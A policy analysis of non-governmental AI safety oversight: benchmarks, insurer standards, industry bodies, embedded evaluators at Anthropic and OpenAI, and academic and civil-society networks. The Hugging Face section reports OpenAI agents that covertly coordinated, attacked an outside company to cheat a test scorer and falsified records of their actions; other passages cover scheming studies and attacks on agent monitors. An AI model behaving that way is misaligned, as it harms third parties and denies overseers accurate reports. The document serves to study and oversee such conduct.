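The grade depends on the share of bad answers a system gives. The threshold for Excellent is fixed, while the thresholds for the other grades depend on how often a reference built from smaller, freely downloadable models gives bad answers. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the reference gives bad answers to 2 per cent of prompts.

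| Grade | Share of bad answers | If the reference fails on 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 per cent | Below 0.1 per cent |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's share | Below 1 per cent |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference's share | 1 to 3 per cent |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference's share | 3 to 6 per cent |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's share | Above 6 per cent |

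No system got "excellent" in the first round. Anthropic's Claude models got "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model got "good".

AILuminate overlaps with the government institutes' work but does not replace it. It measures how often an ordinary-looking request gets a harmful answer, but not how much a determined attacker could achieve over a long conversation or what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Kohli found that AI judges on a panel often make the same mistakes, and AILuminate's automatic grading also has this weakness.

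### AIUC-1, a standard written by an insurer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. One of its founders had worked at Anthropic and another at METR. The company wrote the standard with advice from security specialists, lawyers and academics, but it controls the content.

The standard is for businesses that sell or use AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To get a certificate, a business has an outside auditor check its controls, and testers try to make the agent fail. The certificate can help the business buy insurance.

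An insurer has a reason to be strict that a developer lacks, because a lax standard would lead to more claims. However, a very strict standard would drive away some customers. An insurer's interest in safety is also limited to the losses its policies cover. It has much less reason to worry about a disaster too large for any insurer to pay for, the kind of risk that most concerns the Forum and the government institutes.

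### Whether developers should write the rules

Critics of industry networks object that an association of developers will write rules that suit developers. Defenders usually reply that only developers have the operational knowledge to write good rules, since they run the models and see the attacks on them.

The Frontier Model Forum's advice on incident reporting gives the objection some support. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum recommended defining reportable incidents precisely, with input from the companies that would have to report them. It also recommended deadlines that allow for thorough analysis, and rules that stop voluntary sharing from triggering a duty to report. Each proposal is reasonable by itself, because too many trivial reports could hide a serious one, and companies will share less if sharing gets them into trouble. But together the proposals would mostly let companies tell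 the state less, and later, and the Forum did not suggest a minimum list of incidents that companies should always report.

Meserole's testimony is similar. He said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels, one of which the Forum runs, "rather than creating entirely new channels".

There is also evidence on the other side. The Forum's admission rules require safety reviews that can stop a release, which is a real constraint if members follow them. Some large developers, including Meta, a member of MLCommons, received middling grades on AILuminate. MLCommons's open membership probably helped, because a consortium of more than a hundred organisations has less reason to protect any one of them than an association of six.

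The reply about operational knowledge is partly right. Companies see attempted attacks on their models in their own logs, and an outsider would struggle to assemble a comparable collection of jailbreaks. But the Forum's own publications show that people outside the companies also have important knowledge. A biosecurity group wrote the virology test, and the report on third-party assessments recommends outside assessors because developers may lack expertise in biology or access to classified information.

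Developers need not have the final say even where only they have the relevant knowledge, because a government institute could collect their evidence and write the rule itself. This is harder while the companies pool their evidence in a channel that governments can't see, so the companies are partly responsible for their advantage in knowledge.

The jailbreak rating system is a reasonable compromise between the two positions. Experts from the companies drafted it, but anyone can comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The main weakness is that the Forum will consult its members when it reviews the comments. It could mitigate this by publishing the comments and explaining why it rejected some of them.

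Government oversight will matter more if industry bodies start to enforce rules. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned a standards body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. The body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can reject its rules. The companies had first wanted federal oversight for their body too, but the plan stalled inside the Trump administration.

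The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some thought the US institute lacked the resources for increasingly complex testing and wanted to supplement the institute's tests. Others in the industry feared that the body would shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. If the body did test models, it would do much of the US institute's work while being controlled by the companies it tested. The planners had not settled how the two would divide that work.

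## Independent evaluators and the access companies give them

Independent evaluators are organisations, separate from both the developer and the state, that test AI systems or review a developer's safety practices. Unlike the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, they do not answer to an association of the companies they test. But a company can still decide much of what an evaluator sees, even if it has no say over the evaluator's conclusions.

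### The main evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents. It began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate in September 2026.

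Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, or secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether the developer's safeguards would catch it. SecureBio specialises in biology and wrote the virology test that the AI Safety Fund paid for. Transluce, whose chief executive is the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, has evaluated how models handle mental health. Goodfire, a company that works with OpenAI alongside some of these evaluators, does interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings.

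METR also works with governments. It lists itself as a member of the consortium around the US institute and a partner of UK AISI, and it gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. In 2024 it commented on the US institute's draft guidance on misuse, asking for more guidance on how to bring out a model's abilities. An evaluator that helps an institute improve its tests complements the institute's work, although the two may then share some blind spots.

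### From testing a model to working inside the company

The older kind of evaluation is a short test through an API, an interface for sending a model tasks and receiving its answers. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this way before its release in June. The evaluators ran it on 38 of their hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper bound on its abilities by finding a level of difficulty it couldn't handle. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the evaluators could not set a bound.

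They still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had given them a little extra evidence about the model's abilities. They wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

This problem gets worse as models improve, because a fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy and hard new tasks take time to write. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

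A test just before release may also come too late, since a company's own staff can use a model long before the public does. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before deployment. That November, METR (2025) announced plans to assess the risk at each company as a whole instead of focusing on single models. It tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) covered the AI agents that these companies use internally. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

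Embedded evaluation gives evaluators more access by placing them inside the company. There they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to the people making those decisions, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A tester with an API might find that a model refuses dangerous requests, while an embedded evaluator might also learn that staff had skipped a safety check to meet a launch date.

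An embedded evaluator's work partly overlaps with the US institute's. The institute's agreements with developers provide for tests of models, whereas an embedded evaluator also examines the company.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September 2026, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. On the same day, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 people called on every frontier company to embed evaluators and proposed five conditions:

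1. The evaluator is independent. No frontier company owns or governs it, has other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on its findings. It keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
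4. The company cannot retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering finding. This requires protection from lawsuits, and funding that would continue after such a finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees. There are exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

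The signatories presented embedded evaluation as a supplement to wider public transparency. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. These people all signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not show which organisations belong to the Forum.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard is better evidence that evaluators are working together. The signatories cited it as an example of how to turn conditions like theirs into defined terms. They pointed to its early adoption in Transluce's mental health evaluation, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's principles for its AI work. If evaluators insist on the same terms, a company will find it harder to pick the evaluator that asks for the least.

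The first condition could exclude some large firms. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and it would meet the condition only if it had no other significant business with Anthropic.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) compares their access to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

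METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. In May, before this arrangement, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions.

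METR reviewed the August edition with much more access, including to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic can still remove the evidence behind such judgements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and how much its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it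 could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. The Forum's third condition is stricter because it allows redactions only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Each assessor gets access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its assessment needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training).

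Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. One covers training incentives, and the other covers evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect a scheming model. The team will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it during internal use
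- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. If Apollo had no independent evidence and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over information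 that nobody wrote down.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

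| Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's staff |
| Several evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others in early talks | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Transparency | METR can disclose redactions, but Anthropic may redact any non-public information | Apollo can explain redactions, but what staff say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
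| Protection from retaliation | METR's policy is to take no payment for such assessments, so there is no fee to withhold | METR has the same policy here |
| Employee-level access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Limited to what each assessment needs |

The clearest difference is in access. An evaluator with the same access as an employee can follow up an unexpected clue, while one given access for a single assessment may first have to persuade the company that the clue is relevant.

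### What OpenAI promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to follow Anthropic in embedding evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements do not meet this pledge, although he welcomes them and thinks the assessors are good choices. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, in which companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

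OpenAI's claim about the accord is plausible, as Mowshowitz concedes, but it does not answer the criticism. OpenAI can keep a promise to work with outsiders through four partnerships and still not treat them like employees, as it also promised. It could still keep that second promise by widening access in a later phase.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune (2026).

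In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On their last visit they received a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They significantly expanded and revised their report after both return visits. Without the extra days, which depended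 on OpenAI's goodwill, the report would have been much weaker.

OpenAI also limited the evaluators' investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar message boards in training since May and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The quality of the company's safeguards and of its internal investigation was out of scope too.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got over a thousand transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

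OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

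They also acknowledged, with unusual frankness, that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The Forum's condition on retaliation would not remove this pressure, because a company can decline to invite anyone next time, and only an institute with legal powers to investigate could proceed without an invitation.

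The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One automated search missed several cases in which agents had tampered with their records. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the incident. Since AI judges tend to accept errors they would make themselves, an investigation like this would benefit from a second check with another company's model.

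### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the newspaper's description of the recipient as "a third-party AI safety organization". That description could fit METR or several other groups.

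OpenAI told reporters that its investigation had confirmed that three researchers it had fired, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers denied this in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

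The next day OpenAI defended the dismissals, citing a "significant breach of trust", and said it had not fired the three for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that all three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident, but their involvement does not show why OpenAI dismissed them. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed.

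The case matters for embedded evaluation whichever side is right. The Forum's fifth condition depends on staff speaking candidly with evaluators, but its fourth protects only evaluators, not staff, from retaliation. An employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator has good reason to say little. Companies could reduce this problem by stating in writing which subjects staff may discuss with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish them for doing so.

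### What access can establish

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. An evaluator can have an office, a laptop and every document, but no reliable way to tell from them whether a model is safe. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

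In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of the evaluator METR, writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but AI companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a good score may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on those tests.

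METR ran into this difficulty at Anthropic. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it meant. With greater access, METR had learned more of what Anthropic knew, but Anthropic's own researchers had no clear answer to share.

Access is still worth having. METR needed inside data to judge that Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold, and the second and third visits to OpenAI improved the Hugging Face report. But letting more than one group examine the evidence is especially important when experts disagree about how to read it. Anthropic said it made redactions because the material could help other developers, but that does not rule out showing the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government institute that can keep it confidential.

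## Academic and civil-society networks

Most academics and civil-society groups have less access to AI companies than independent evaluators do. They work mainly from published research and company disclosures, and can rarely test unreleased models. Some try to establish what scientists agree on, others grade companies' safety practices, and others speak for the people AI affects.

### Scientists who meet across borders

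The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mostly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started the dialogues in October 2023. Policy experts, company staff and a few officials also take part, and Chinese institutions have hosted some of the meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of each statement up to 2025. The signatories in Venice included a researcher from Anthropic, the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute.

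The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Packard is also a donor to the AI Safety Fund.

Each meeting has produced a short joint statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the latest.

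| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated global action on research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | Bans on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
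| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verifying safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Mandatory safety evaluations, and red lines that an international body would help to verify |
| London, 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Protection for critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards, better evaluation |

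The London request is probably the easiest for rival governments to accept, because a state can want to keep criminals out of its hospitals' computers without believing that AI might escape human control. The signatories also predicted that non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

The effect of the statements is unclear. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented the statements to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers reported that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. In September 2025, campaigners launched a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. The call and the statements both use the phrase "red lines", but this does not show that the dialogues led to the call.

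Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The article credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties. The first of those treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came in 1963, six years after the first conference, so three years may be too short to judge the AI dialogues.

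Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a general case for meetings like these because scientists can admit uncertainty more easily than politicians can. It also cautions that some scientists have political biases, and that policymakers can co-opt supposedly independent experts or blame them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has closer ties to government. The countries at the Bletchley summit wanted a shared account of the science, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second:

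1. A team of more than 30 writers, most of them from universities and research groups, drafts the chapters.
2. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
3. The combined draft goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior scientists, and to companies and civil-society groups.
4. The writers and the chair consider the comments and make the changes they think appropriate.

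The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) includes rules, written for the first report, that let the chair, Bengio, decide the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording. If the governments' nominees can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their views noted in a footnote or appendix but can't block the text. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

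Staff of UK AISI and of Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, serve as the secretariat. The work is largely administrative, but the 2024 rules also had the secretariat coordinate edits after the panel's comments and advise the chair on whom to recruit, which gives a government institute some informal influence. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term home for the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

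The report is part governmental and part non-governmental, judged by who founded it, who funds it, who controls publication and who could close it. Governments started it, and Britain could severely disrupt it by withdrawing the staff it provides. But an academic controls what the report publishes, so it is closer to a non-governmental body than its origins suggest.

The report also complements the government institutes. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* argues that the institutes can give scientific bodies expertise and speed, and gain legitimacy and wider participation in return. Participation in the report differs from membership in the Network. China nominated a member of the report's panel but is outside the Network, while the United States belongs to the Network but is not on the report's list of nominating countries.

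A yearly report goes out of date quickly, though. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described an Anthropic system, Mythos, that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

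### Grading the companies

The Index is a report card on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company runs human uplift trials, how well its models do on safety benchmarks, and whether its whistleblowing policy protects staff.

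The institute's staff collect the evidence, mostly from public documents, and send each company a survey. Five of the nine companies answered this time. xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know best and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall grade.

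| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Existential safety and information sharing each count for a sixth of the overall grade, so a company can raise its average considerably by being open about plans that the experts think inadequate.

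Two of the information-sharing indicators are odd measures of safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable. A careful company might reasonably decline to sign. The experts can give these indicators little weight, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether they did.

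One of the experts objected to the domain on current harms, calling it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The domain relies heavily on benchmarks, which miss problems such as self-harm after conversations with chatbots, damage to education and environmental costs. The Future of Life Institute largely conceded the point, replying that many of these problems are hard to measure, attribute or compare across companies. It said that readers should treat benchmark results as a floor and that it would widen the domain in future. It had already added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. The domain, though incomplete, still makes up a sixth of every company's grade.

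SaferAI, a research non-profit, has a narrower project. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what twelve companies commit to in their safety frameworks. It uses 65 weighted criteria to judge how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and who is responsible. Fixed weights make the scores easier for others to reproduce, but the Index's experts have more freedom to mark a company down for an unusual failure.

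The Index uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain, though its own experts do the scoring. The projects also share people. Russell graded companies for the Index, helped found the IDAIS dialogues and is a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the report's chapters. Among the Index's other graders, David Krueger was a founding research director at UK AISI, and Yi Zeng is the dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Such overlap is natural in a small field, and these people are well qualified, but when the dialogues, the report and the ratings all describe a risk as serious, that is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three separate groups.

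A rating also holds only as long as the company keeps the framework it was based on. The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near a danger point. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a fuller framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU may have influenced its decision to publish more than the Index did.

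The raters mostly substitute for government institutes here. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access to unreleased models would risk losing that access by publicly giving the company an F, whereas a rater who uses public documents has little access to lose. But the raters' evidence is weaker. The Future of Life Institute admits that it must take company reports as truthful and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

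### Speaking for the people affected

Most people in these networks are experts on advanced AI. Their concerns may differ from those of a clerk whose job is disappearing or someone denied a loan by a biased system.

The Partnership on AI tries to bring companies together with groups that represent such people. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in 2016, and universities, media organisations and civil-society groups later joined. Companies and foundations fund it, and it writes guidance on topics such as AI-generated media and the release of powerful models. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

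Other groups have organised without the companies. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, and religious and parents' organisations. The Future of Life Institute also signed it. According to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the institute runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, so it grades companies while lobbying for laws that would bind them. That is a reason to look closely at its choice of indicators, though the outside graders offer some protection.

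Rights groups complain that government institutes concentrate on catastrophes and neglect existing harms. The clearest dispute was in Britain, where the government renamed its institute in February 2025 and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, especially those to security, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI's effects on society, was alarmed that the government had explicitly excluded bias.

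The International AI Safety Report has narrowed in a similar way. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition dropped them as separate subjects. Bengio explains the narrower scope by saying that a report on new frontier risks is especially useful because the evidence on them is so uncertain, and that it can complement a new UN scientific panel with a broader remit. The criticism applies less to labour, since the 2026 edition still has a section on jobs. It also covers fraud and non-consensual intimate images.

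This division of work makes sense if someone does the other half. According to the United Nations, its panel produces annual reports and briefs, which is not the same as testing models. Government institutes do test for some everyday harms, as in the Singapore-led exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. But tests for help with bioweapons or cyberattacks might not reveal that a model treats job applicants differently by ethnicity.

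### A seat at the table

Civil-society groups do have some formal ways to take part in this work. About 30 of them, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed the 2026 safety report. The Partnership on AI joined the US institute's consortium in 2024. In May 2026 Singapore invited civil society to an exchange with developers, academics and government institutes. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on research priorities there, and they settled on societal resilience, autonomous agents and models with downloadable weights. These arrangements let groups comment or advise, but not add discrimination to an institute's list of tests.

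When the International Network first met, the think tank New America argued in *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) that the Network's technical experts were not enough. It proposed a series of dialogues for 2025 among civil society, academics, policymakers and business, loosely inspired by Pugwash. The original Pugwash meeting had 22 eminent scientists, so the dialogues would have included a much broader group.

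Other organisations have since held meetings of this kind. AI Safety Connect brings together policymakers, companies and academics twice a year, at AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). In its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect joined two other civil-society groups in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The statement also lists systematic human rights violations and the manipulation of children among the crises to prevent, so at least some campaigners see no need to choose between present and future harms.

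The largest new forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which met in July 2026. The General Assembly resolution that created it opens it to governments and "all relevant stakeholders." Six months of consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An institute that hears about the public's priorities only through its own government could therefore get them wrong.

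## The United States

In February 2024 NIST, the US institute's parent agency, convened the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a formal channel through which companies, universities, non-profits and some state and local governments would help it develop ways to measure and test AI. Since then the government has rewritten the consortium's purpose, renamed the institute twice and encouraged companies to hire outside auditors.

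### The consortium

Organisations had 75 days, until 15 January 2024, to send NIST a letter of interest in joining its AI safety consortium. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, NIST received more than 600 letters, and by 8 February the consortium had over 200 members. Each member had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory), or a substitute if the law barred it from signing one. METR joined, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed the consortium in a statement that NIST published. The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI also joined, so the consortium included evaluators, developers and civil society.

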